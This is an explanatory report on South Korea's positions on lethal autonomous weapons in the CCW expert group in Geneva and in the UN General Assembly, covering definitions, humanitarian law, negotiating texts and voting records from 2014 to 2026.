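# South Korea's positions on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations

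## What are the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and where does South Korea take part?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Governments discuss them in two places at the United Nations. In Geneva, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The group can adopt a decision only if no member objects. In New York, the General Assembly has voted on a resolution on LAWS every year since 2023. These resolutions need only a majority to pass, but they are not binding. South Korea, called the "Republic of Korea" in UN documents, takes part in both Geneva and New York.

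### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, in large part because future rules could restrict any weapon the definition covers. A government that owns or wants such a weapon therefore has a reason to prefer a definition that excludes it. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a May 2025 briefing, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the GGE, listed some of the disputes: whether to include existing defensive systems, what part a human operator must play, and whether to separate lethal weapons from non-lethal ones. Existing defensive systems include warship guns that have for decades been able to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and a broad definition would cover them.

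The experts did move closer to common wording. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand, or if its user means only to destroy equipment and kills nobody.

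The final wording, of September 2026, excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing themselves, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). On 4 September, in den Bosch read his understanding of the text into the record, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. On his reading, the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The exception also applies if personnel choose a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system selects among them, the system is a LAWS. So a weapon sent against the six tanks at a given crossroads could fall under the exception, while one sent to find any tank in a valley would be a LAWS.

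In den Bosch called all this a "working characterization". The next speaker, from Türkiye, accepted it as a description that leaves later understandings open, and added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a text defining LAWS, but the states did not go that far. South Korea has its own working definition.

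### The law that already applies

The states in the talks accept that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, covers these weapons however they are defined. Three of its rules come up repeatedly.

- Distinction: an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objects. A tank is a lawful target and the ambulance behind it is not.
- Proportionality: an attacker must not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A commander may not flatten an occupied block of flats to kill one sniper.
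- Precautions: an attacker must take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians. A pilot who can let a bus clear the bridge, and still hit the bridge, has to wait.

States also agree that the law places these duties on states and people, not on machines. They disagree about whether the existing rules are sufficient when a machine picks the target. Russia sees no convincing case for further restrictions, and the United States argued in a November 2026 paper that nobody had shown a need for them. States that want a treaty answer that general principles leave each government to decide what those principles require of an autonomous weapon.

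### A convention that moves only by consensus

The CCW itself consists of general provisions. Its restrictions are in five attached protocols, each on one type of weapon or its effects. States join each protocol separately and are bound only by those they join. The convention has 128 parties. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, often cited as a ban that came before the weapon's first use, had 111 by May 2026. States have not added a protocol since the one on explosive remnants of war in 2003, as Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. When diplomats in Geneva speak of a "legally binding instrument" on LAWS, they usually mean a sixth protocol, since a political declaration or a set of guidelines would not be legally binding.

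The CCW decides by consensus, without a vote, so a single party can block any proposal, on procedure or substance, even if all the others support it. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers' participation, and the annual meeting was held informally, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The next year's meeting had no candidate for chair until mid-October. According to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), a Ugandan ambassador was then nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one, with no general debate. States could still submit papers, and South Korea used its own, the Republic of Korea's *Working paper* (2025), to express "deep regret" at the shortened meeting and the "current political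 impasse".

Løvold, who writes on disarmament from Geneva, relays the criticism that the CCW's consensus rule amounts to a veto and tends to produce the lowest common denominator, or nothing. In den Bosch defended the slower process. He said the CCW's members include all the major military powers, and he would rather take extra time to keep everybody on board than have a quick fix with little support among the states that matter militarily. By September 2026, 70 of the 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. That count comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Although 70 parties are a majority, they could not open negotiations because the CCW decides by consensus.

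### From guiding principles to a rolling text

The parties first took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016, a Review Conference, where CCW parties meet about every five years to decide on future work, created the GGE, which began work in 2017. Despite the name, its members are national delegations, and any party may attend. Other states, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), academics and campaigners attend as observers.

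In 2019 the group agreed on 11 brief, general guiding principles, which the parties endorsed that November. Under these, IHL applies fully to LAWS, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should check the legality of new weapons before adopting them. Two other principles are that the CCW is an appropriate place for the discussion and that the technology should not be anthropomorphised. None of the 11 bans any type of autonomous weapon.

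In November 2023, the parties gave the group a more definite task. It was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. The group was to meet for ten days a year and report to the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, finishing before the end of 2025 if possible. In den Bosch called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula". "Elements" are material for an agreement, not the agreement itself, and an "instrument" could be a protocol or voluntary guidelines. Because "without prejudging its nature" left that choice open, both states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could accept the mandate.

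To carry it out, in den Bosch put forward a draft, known as the rolling text, at the group's second session in 2024 and kept revising it. He introduced it as his "best guess" at what the elements could look like, and arranged it in five "boxes": what a LAWS is, how IHL applies, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility. The third box follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach, prohibiting the autonomous weapons that no one can use lawfully and regulating the rest.

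By December 2025 the draft prohibited using LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects a user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For other systems, the standard was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to secure that control by limiting the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a system could carry out on its own. A system was not to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and either its users had to be able to deactivate it in time or it had to be able to disable itself. Further provisions covered legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily). All of it was provisional, because no part had consensus until the whole text did.

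The group adopted its final report on Friday 4 September 2026. (AFP dated the deal to Saturday; the chair had stopped the clock on Friday evening with work still to do.) A few days later, at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch presented the agreed elements as "a monumental result". The Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In a paper summarised by 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said that the group had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict beyond restating general principles of IHL, and that a proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had been left out despite wide support. The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

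### The General Assembly

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, each with one vote. Disarmament resolutions pass through it in two stages. States first negotiate a draft in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, which votes in October or November. The draft then goes to the plenary, the full Assembly, usually in December. Both have the same members, so the second vote tends to resemble the first, though the totals can shift as delegations change their minds or miss a vote. A draft becomes a resolution of the Assembly only after the plenary adopts it. Its "L." number as a committee draft then changes to one such as 79/62, which means the 62nd resolution of the Assembly's 79th session.

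A state can vote yes, vote no or abstain, and abstentions do not count towards the majority. It can also deliver an explanation of vote, alone or with others, to say why it voted as it did and which parts of the text it does not accept.

Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can recommend action on disarmament but cannot impose it, so a resolution on LAWS creates no duty for any army. It can, however, start work within the UN itself. The Austrian ambassador Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium*, recalls that Austria and a cross-regional group of countries tabled the first resolution in 2023, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and that a second in 2024 set up informal consultations in New York. These appeal to treaty supporters partly because they are open to states outside the CCW. The Assembly can also urge the CCW in Geneva to act. In October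 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for a draft calling on the CCW to move to negotiations, though the CCW parties remained free to decline.

### Who speaks for South Korea

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is responsible for both tracks. Its permanent mission in Geneva speaks in the GGE and at CCW meetings, and its permanent mission in New York speaks in the First Committee and votes there and in the plenary. UN records generally attribute both missions' statements and votes to the Republic of Korea. Sometimes South Korea joins a statement that another country reads out for a group. The group agrees on the wording together, so it may differ from what South Korea would have chosen alone.

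South Korea is one of the more active delegations in Geneva. Automated Decision Research counted interventions at the GGE's last two sessions and found that South Korea was one of 26 countries that spoke at least five times in March 2026. By the last morning of the final session, 4 September, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had made ten or more national interventions. These counts don't show which positions a delegation supported.

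In its *Working Paper* (2024), South Korea called the GGE "the most appropriate forum" for developing rules on LAWS, welcomed the rolling text, and hoped that the New York consultations would help the GGE fulfil its mandate. It spoke at those consultations on 12 May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). South Korea's 2024 and 2025 papers for the CCW in Geneva both refer readers to a joint statement in the First Committee in New York for a fuller account of its position.

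Outside the UN talks, South Korea and the Netherlands began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The summits deal with military uses of AI in general, and their outcome documents are voluntary.

### Timeline, 2014 to November 2026

- May 2014: CCW parties hold their first informal meeting of experts on LAWS.
- December 2016: The Fifth Review Conference creates the GGE.
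- November 2017: The GGE holds its first session.
- November 2019: CCW parties endorse the 11 guiding principles.
- December 2021: The Sixth Review Conference renews the GGE's mandate.
- October 2022: Seventy states make a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly.
- February 2023: The Netherlands hosts the first REAIM summit, in The Hague.
- November 2023: CCW parties agree on the mandate to formulate elements of an instrument.
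- December 2023: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on LAWS.
- 2024: The GGE's chair introduces the rolling text.
- September 2024: South Korea hosts the second REAIM summit, in Seoul.
- December 2024: The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/62.
- May 2025: States hold informal consultations in New York.
- November 2025: The First Committee adopts a third draft resolution on LAWS; CCW parties hold their one-day meeting.
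- February 2026: Spain hosts the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña.
- 4 September 2026: The GGE adopts its final report.
- 29 October 2026: The First Committee adopts a draft resolution calling for negotiations in the CCW.
- 16–21 November 2026: The Seventh Review Conference meets in Geneva and agrees to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, as reported in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

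## What would South Korea prohibit, and what would it allow?

South Korea would prohibit autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully and regulate the rest. It does not accept that international humanitarian law always requires human involvement, and on this it disagrees with many of the states that want a treaty. It set out its position most fully in a submission of 24 May 2024 to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting states' views on lethal autonomous weapons. The United Nations published the submission with the other replies in document A/79/88.

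### A broad definition

South Korea's "working understanding" of LAWS covers any weapon that "will be able to identify, select and engage targets" without an operator stepping in after activation. A weapon must be capable of all three functions. The ICRC's (2026) wider definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets. The GGE also settled on three functions. Norway told the group on 31 August 2026 that accepting this had been "a big concession", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

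South Korea's definition has no other conditions. It covers weapons even if they do not use AI or are not designed to kill people, and it does not exempt defensive systems. Some other governments proposed narrower definitions in the same UN collection. Russia wanted to include only fully autonomous uncrewed weapons and to exclude ammunition. The Philippines wanted to exclude missile defences, arguing that they only respond to an attack already on its way.

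South Korea can define LAWS broadly because, under its approach, calling a weapon a LAWS does not make it illegal. The line it draws between the two tiers matters more than the definition.

### A narrow prohibition

The submission calls for a balance between "humanitarian considerations and military necessity". Military necessity is the principle that armed forces may use the force they need to defeat an enemy, unless the law forbids it. South Korea wrote that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances, and that the GGE's approach should be "practical, realistic and pragmatic".

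South Korea would prohibit weapons that "by their nature" cannot be used in accordance with international humanitarian law. It gave as examples weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering and weapons that are inherently indiscriminate. A machine that attacked anything warm, without being able to tell a soldier from a farmer, could fall into the second group. A general clause covers weapons that are unlawful by nature for some other reason.

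IHL already forbids armies to use such weapons. The prohibition would therefore add little to the law, although an explicit list might make it harder for a government to claim that a doubtful system was legal. Most of the practical effect would have to come from the second tier, and here South Korea was less definite. It called for "continued discussion" on how to regulate other LAWS, and named several measures to reduce risk:

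- training for military personnel;
- a responsible chain of human command and control across the weapon's whole life cycle;
- safeguards such as data protection;
- exchanges between states about their policies and what they have learned.

South Korea said its "basic position" was "well defined" in a joint working paper, CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.4/Rev.2, and referred readers there for more detail. The paper is a set of draft articles that South Korea submitted to the GGE in 2023 with the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Japan, among others. Under the draft, states would not design autonomous weapons to attack civilians, or to carry out attacks in which the harm to civilians would invariably be excessive. The regulatory measures include limits on a system's targets and on where and for how long it operates. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental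 Experts* (2024) lists a later version, with Estonia among the sponsors.

The paper has a preamble and articles like a treaty, but states could adopt the articles as either a binding protocol or a voluntary text. In the preamble to the March 2023 version, circulated by the CCW GGE (2023), the sponsors wrote that they wished "to clarify how existing cardinal principles of IHL" remain applicable. Their prohibitions and measures were meant to help states meet their existing duties, so even a binding protocol would mostly have spelled out those duties.

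### Does the law require a human?

In the most disputed sentence of its 2024 submission, South Korea wrote that "a degree of human involvement is not necessarily a requirement" for complying with international humanitarian law (IHL). It wrote that whether human involvement is required depends on the case, and that the central tests are distinction, proportionality and precautions.

A reasonable argument for this position is that requiring a person to approve every shot could fail to protect civilians, because that person can still break all three rules. The requirement could also rule out a machine that shoots down an incoming rocket over an empty sea, which may break none of them.

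The opposing argument is that these rules call for judgments only people can make. Whether harm to civilians is "excessive" depends on the value of the military advantage, which can change between a weapon's launch and its strike. People must also answer for the result. Mun-eon Park, a specialist in the law of autonomous weapons with a doctorate from Seoul National University, develops this point in *Restrictions on AI Weapons in Specific Situations* (2025), an expert note written for a commission that grew out of the REAIM summits. Park agrees that human control "is not a legal concept", but argues that if a weapon kills unlawfully with nobody in control, it is difficult to hold anyone responsible because no one could have foreseen the result. Park would prohibit fully autonomous weapons without human control "in principle". The note gives Park's own view and is not a government position.

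Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) goes further than the South Korean government on the same point. The organisation asked states to prohibit any system that inherently lacks meaningful human control, or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". It treats the lack of control as reason enough for a ban, whereas South Korea would ask whether anybody could use the weapon lawfully.

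South Korea's claim is consistent with its own call for a "responsible chain of human command and control" only if "human involvement" means an operator taking part in a particular attack. South Korea did not spell out that narrow reading. Under it, a commander can be responsible for sending out a weapon, and for the limits set on it, without approving each target. Read literally, though, "a degree of human involvement" would include that commander too. South Korea also wrote that the risk measures, including the chain of command, were needed "to ensure distinction and proportionality". If a human chain of command is needed to ensure distinction, then complying with the law requires some human involvement in this broader sense.

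In a 2025 submission on military AI generally, the Republic of Korea wrote that "appropriate human involvement needs to be maintained", including through measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. A government can favour human involvement as a policy while denying that the law always requires it, so this is not necessarily a reversal. The word "appropriate" also does not specify how much involvement is needed.

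The GGE's own reports contain a similar ambiguity. In its 2023 report, adopted by consensus, the group wrote that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law", according to an ICRC submission to the Secretary-General. The group did not put "human" before "control" in that sentence, and states were still arguing three years later about where to use the word.

### The language of 2015

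South Korea had earlier used "meaningful human control", the phrase that treaty supporters prefer. At the CCW's 2015 meeting of experts, it said it was "wary" of fully autonomous weapons that "remove meaningful human control from the operation loop". It cited possible malfunctions, a possible gap in accountability, and ethical concerns.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) quoted this statement in a letter to the foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, on 5 March 2018. Two weeks earlier KAIST, a leading South Korean science and technology university, had opened a research centre on AI and defence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The centre's announced projects included AI-based command and decision systems and "smart object tracking". The campaign asked the government to respond to reports that the centre would develop fully autonomous weapons, and to adopt a national law preventing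 them. The letter did not show that KAIST was building such weapons. In April, after researchers abroad threatened to boycott the university, its president said KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

South Korea's 2024 submission keeps two of the three concerns from its 2015 statement in some form. It gives accountability as a reason for risk measures, and its call for safeguards could cover malfunctions. It omits the ethical concern and the phrase "meaningful human control". South Korea had been "wary" of these weapons but had not called for a ban, so it did not abandon an earlier demand. It changed its test from whether a human is in control to whether the weapon can comply with IHL.

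### What South Korea wanted from the rolling text

South Korea supported the drafting from the start. In November 2024 it described In den Bosch's text and his efforts to build consensus as "highly valuable and constructive". By November 2025, 44 states had signed a working paper saying they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Automated Decision Research. In its own paper that month, South Korea urged the group to fulfil its mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion", but did not say whose conclusion it meant.

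South Korea's remarks became more specific at the final session. On 1 September 2026 the delegates discussed four paragraphs on the human role. Until then the draft had required "human judgment and control". In March the United States had refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations rejected as too weak (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). In den Bosch now suggested "control and human judgment".

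The new word order matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". The US delegate explained that weapons have had automated control measures for decades, which carry out judgments people have already made. Portugal objected that the new wording could allow control with no human in the loop. Egypt feared that a system might meet the requirement through technical controls alone, with human judgment as "an afterthought". In den Bosch tried to satisfy both sides by adding a second sentence, which allows people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine that the attack will comply with IHL.

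South Korea welcomed the reversal and said it brought the group closer to consensus, according to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting. Its delegate gave no legal argument for the change in a short speech that also covered four other points. But the wording is easier to reconcile with South Korea's 2024 position that human involvement is not always required, because it does not require control to be directly human.

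- Optional measures. South Korea regarded the draft's ways of exercising control, such as limits on targets, as examples, and said that which of them are feasible depends on the operation, the people and the weapon. France also said that not all of them are always necessary. Ireland wanted the list to be mandatory, and warned that otherwise the group would be "left with restating IHL".
- Number of engagements. South Korea supported deleting a limit on how many attacks a system may carry out on its own, because a limit on the "scale of operation" could cover it. Germany took the same view. Egypt wanted the limit back as one of the few safeguards anyone could count and verify.
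- Applicable law. In den Bosch's draft referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL". South Korea was open to a phrase from the CCW's preamble, "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict". India preferred this phrase because it kept out bodies of law not meant for war. Human Rights Watch favoured the broader wording because it took in human rights law.
- Continuing human judgment. Ireland proposed that people must keep the ability to judge whether the weapon's use will be lawful, and to act on that judgment, "throughout the operation of the system". It wanted to stop one decision before activation from standing in for human judgment indefinitely.

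South Korea said it appreciated the effort behind the Irish proposal but needed more time to understand new concepts such as "retention". This was the closest its remarks that day came to answering the case for mandatory human control directly, but it did not address the substance. Germany liked most of the proposal but objected more precisely that "throughout the operation" might imply constant oversight, which IHL does not require.

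Earlier that morning South Korea had also spoken on the definition's exception for weapons whose users choose the specific target themselves. Brazil worried about loitering munitions, drones that can circle for hours before they strike, because a user might pick the target without knowing what would surround it by then. Brazil therefore wanted the exception to apply only if the user had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. Singapore replied that no one can determine those, since the weather may change or the enemy may move, and suggested that users should "take into account the anticipated circumstances". South Korea backed Singapore's wording as balanced and practical. Brazil said this wording would defeat the purpose, because a user could meet the condition and still not know what the weapon would find. The final text refers to the timing of the attack, as the United States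 had suggested.

South Korea's position was close to that of the United States on most of these points, and it said it shared "similar sentiments" with the US delegation on the list of measures. Citing a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources, Yu (2026) writes in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text during the final 15 hours and removed a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, along with provisions on ethical considerations and on human review of targets chosen by AI. Yu does not attribute any of these cuts to South Korea.

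### A sentry gun and a missile interceptor

A gun guarding a fenced stretch of border in wartime might detect a person, aim, and then wait for an operator to look at the picture and decide whether to fire. In this mode, the gun is not a LAWS under South Korea's definition, because the operator intervenes before the attack. IHL still applies, and an operator who fires at a soldier trying to surrender violates it. The operator's approval also means little if the operator cannot check what the machine reports. Park calls such approval a "rubber stamp" and treats the machine as the real killer.

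If the gun can fire without human approval, it is a LAWS, but South Korea's test does not automatically prohibit it. Bullets aimed at one person are not indiscriminate by nature, and a government could argue that only enemy soldiers would enter the strip. But the gun might also encounter soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered, or civilians fleeing across the border. If it could not recognise such people in any place it might be used, it would belong in the prohibited tier. If it could operate lawfully in some places, South Korea would regulate it, and the army would have to keep it out of the others. Human Rights Watch would want it banned in either case, because it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

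Many real guns could have both an automatic mode and one in which an operator approves every shot. South Korea's definition depends on what a weapon "will be able to" do, so such a gun might count as a LAWS even in the second mode. Under the GGE's 2026 text, it would probably not count in that mode, because the operator chooses the specific target and the time.

South Korea's approach would, by contrast, allow a missile interceptor battery. Once switched on, the battery detects an incoming missile, selects it and launches, perhaps within seconds. It too meets South Korea's definition, even though its target is an object. But an incoming missile is plainly a military target, and the battery would need safeguards against the main dangers, which are falling debris and mistaking an airliner for an attacker. Requiring a person to approve each launch could make the battery useless against a large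 salvo.

Deleting the disputed limit on the number of engagements would help the battery but also remove a useful restraint on the sentry gun. A battery limited to ten launches could not stop an eleventh missile, and Czechia made a similar argument about multiple incoming threats. A sentry gun limited to one burst would have to stop until someone looked at the scene again.

South Korea's best-known sentry gun is the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s for the border with North Korea. It carries a machine gun and can detect and track people. Some accounts describe an automatic mode that can fire without an operator's approval, but the company has said that the gun cannot fire on its own.

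## How has South Korea voted in the General Assembly since 2023, and why?

South Korea voted for the General Assembly's first two resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons, in 2023 and 2024, while arguing that any new rules should come from the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. It explained its reservations jointly with other governments. How it voted on the 2025 and 2026 texts is unconfirmed, though it was not among the five states that opposed the 2026 draft.

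| Date | Text and stage | Main request | For–against–abstaining | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Draft L.56, First Committee | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164–5–8 | Yes |
| 22 December 2023 | Resolution 78/241, plenary | Same | 152–4–11 | Yes |
| 5 November 2024 | Draft L.77, First Committee | Two days of informal consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | Unconfirmed |
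| 2 December 2024 | Resolution 79/62, plenary | Same | 166–3–15 | Yes |
| 6 November 2025 | Draft L.41, First Committee | Work in the CCW towards completing the elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | Unconfirmed |
| 1 December 2025 | Resolution 80/57, plenary | Same | 164–6–7 | Unconfirmed |
| 29 October 2026 | Draft L.37, First Committee | Negotiations in the CCW | 163–5–9 | Not against |

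### A request for a report

Austria submitted the first draft resolution in October 2023. It called for a report by the Secretary-General that would include the views of campaigners, scientists and industry as well as governments. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records separate votes on eleven paragraphs, followed by a vote on the whole draft. South Korea voted for each of the eleven paragraphs and for the draft as a whole.

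One of those paragraphs affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. The committee voted 148 to 1 to keep it, with India against. South Korea's later openness to narrower wording in the GGE is consistent with this vote if South Korea shares the common view that human rights law still applies in wartime.

Another paragraph acknowledged recent conferences on the subject, starting with the 2023 summit in The Hague that South Korea had co-organised. Russia, Belarus, Mali and North Korea voted to delete the paragraph. Iran abstained, objecting that it referred to an event, which Iran did not name, whose organisers had intentionally excluded some UN members.

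The General Assembly's 2023 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, stressed the need to address autonomous weapons "in particular through" the GGE. Russia still saw the resolution as an attempt to move the subject out of Geneva. It called the GGE "the only and best forum", opposed any binding treaty, and voted no. The United States also wanted the work to stay in the GGE and opposed "a parallel process", but it voted yes. It said that the time was not right to negotiate a treaty and that the best basis for progress was the set of draft articles it had submitted with South Korea and five other countries. The US delegate spoke only for the United States, so the remark about timing does not establish South Korea's view.

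That same morning, South Korea abstained on drafts supporting the treaties that ban cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines, neither of which it has joined. The LAWS draft was probably easier to support because it requested a report and did not call for a treaty.

South Korea voted yes again in the plenary in December, according to the UN General Assembly's country-by-country record. Votes in favour fell from 164 to 152, mostly because more delegations were absent.

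### The dispute over New York

The second resolution was harder for supporters of the CCW to accept because it created a new set of meetings. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) provided for two days of informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member and to campaigners, scientists and companies. States were to hold them "in full complementarity with" the GGE and discuss aspects of the Secretary-General's report that the GGE might not have covered in detail. The resolution also cited the Assembly's "near universal membership", whereas about a third of UN members do not belong to the CCW.

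The resolution, which set up consultations, was already a compromise. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that it did not open treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, had vigorously opposed them. Russia rejected even the consultations and voted in the First Committee against each paragraph that set them up, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

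South Korea voted yes again in 2024, as did Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the General Assembly's plenary record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Some of South Korea's usual partners, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, abstained after voting yes in 2023. North Korea moved from abstaining to voting no.

South Korea also joined a group of states in an explanation of vote. Its November 2024 working paper for the CCW referred readers to that explanation for more detail on "the proposed informal consultations", which suggests that its reservations were about these new meetings. South Korea was not hostile to them in the paper, and it supported efforts to inform states outside the CCW, such as the briefings that In den Bosch had given in New York that autumn.

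Ninety-six states attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*. On the first day, Australia read a joint statement for 21 countries, including South Korea, Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. The statement, which appears in the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), is the most detailed argument about the choice of forum that South Korea is known to have endorsed.

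The 21 states called the GGE the "best opportunity to make progress" and said that a process outside it "would take us backwards rather than forwards". They described the New York meeting as a chance to tell other UN members about the GGE's work and invite them to join the CCW. The resolution had also provided for discussion of matters the GGE had not examined closely. South Korea had voted for the meeting and then helped argue for a narrower purpose than the resolution set out.

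Five of the 21 states (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania) had abstained on the resolution and the other 16 had voted yes, so their shared preference for Geneva did not determine how they voted.

South Korea spoke that day after In den Bosch's briefing on the GGE. It does not appear on Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers for any of the later sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. Austria, which had led the resolution, spoke in all five.

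### Back to the CCW

The Assembly did not schedule more consultations in 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" without saying where, and dropped the reference to the Assembly's near-universal membership. It praised the rolling text and called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

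The 2025 resolution had moved towards what South Korea and its partners wanted on the choice of forum. Stop Killer Robots regretted the absence of new consultations and called the resolution "a modest approach" in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). India, which had voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024, voted yes in 2025. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum.

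South Korea's own vote is harder to establish because the UN General Assembly's catalogue entry for the 2025 resolution gives only the total, without a breakdown by country. In its working paper that November, South Korea wrote that future discussions "should continue to take place within the CCW framework", and referred to a joint explanation of position for its views on "the way forward". This was probably the statement that the United Kingdom delivered for a group of states, the only group explanation of the draft in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The United Kingdom had also helped lead the May statement, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, so the two groups may have overlapped. But joining the explanation would not show how South Korea voted, because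 a state can join one whether it votes yes, votes no or abstains.

The votes on individual paragraphs were less lopsided than the vote on the whole draft. In the First Committee, 156 states supported the draft, but only 135 supported the paragraph that mentioned future negotiations, with five against and 13 abstaining. The gap was partly because fewer delegations voted on the paragraphs. The paragraph expressing appreciation for the New York consultations drew 15 abstentions, more than any other, which suggests that states still disagreed about which forum to use.

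South Korea did not co-sponsor Austria's 2025 draft. None of the 21 states behind the May statement was among Austria's 30 co-sponsors. On the day of the committee vote, South Korea's deputy ambassador introduced a different draft, on AI in the military domain (Kim, 2025, *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5*).

In October 2026 the sponsors' new draft called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", where the 2025 text had only mentioned negotiations as a future prospect. The United States, which had voted yes in 2023 and 2024, voted against the draft with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. South Korea did not join its ally in voting no. Løvold names the five opponents but not the nine states that abstained, so South Korea may have voted yes, abstained or missed the vote. Which of these it did matters more than in earlier years, because a yes would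 have supported a call to start negotiating. The plenary usually votes on the committee's drafts in December.

### What a yes vote commits a state to

These resolutions are only recommendations, so a government can vote yes without committing itself to a treaty or even wanting one. The practical steps that followed, a report and two days of talks with no power to make decisions, were also small.

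The wording also lets governments with different aims support the same text. The 2025 resolution uses the word "noting" for the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument. That term is neutral in UN drafting, so a state that votes for the paragraph acknowledges the calls without endorsing them. The resolution's request to CCW parties refers to elements "for an instrument" and, like the GGE's mandate, leaves the instrument's legal form open.

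A yes vote has political weight because other governments and campaigners can cite it later, so states attach explanations. If South Korea had not explained its vote for the New York consultations, treaty supporters could have presented it as support for moving the talks there. The explanation let South Korea support the resolution's general aims while objecting to a second negotiating process. An abstention would have made the objection more visible, but it would also have separated South Korea from a large majority on a text that praised the GGE and acknowledged the 2024 summit in Seoul.

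### Geneva or New York?

In the May 2025 statement, 21 states favoured Geneva partly for its expertise. Delegations to the GGE include military, technical and legal specialists and have worked on the subject for years. The states credited the group with building a shared understanding of how IHL applies, of human responsibility and of accountability, and called it the best chance of an outcome that could win "universal acceptance". In den Bosch similarly defends consensus as a way to keep the major military powers on board. A second process would need many of the same diplomats, and it could give a government that disliked the Geneva draft an excuse to wait for the other process.

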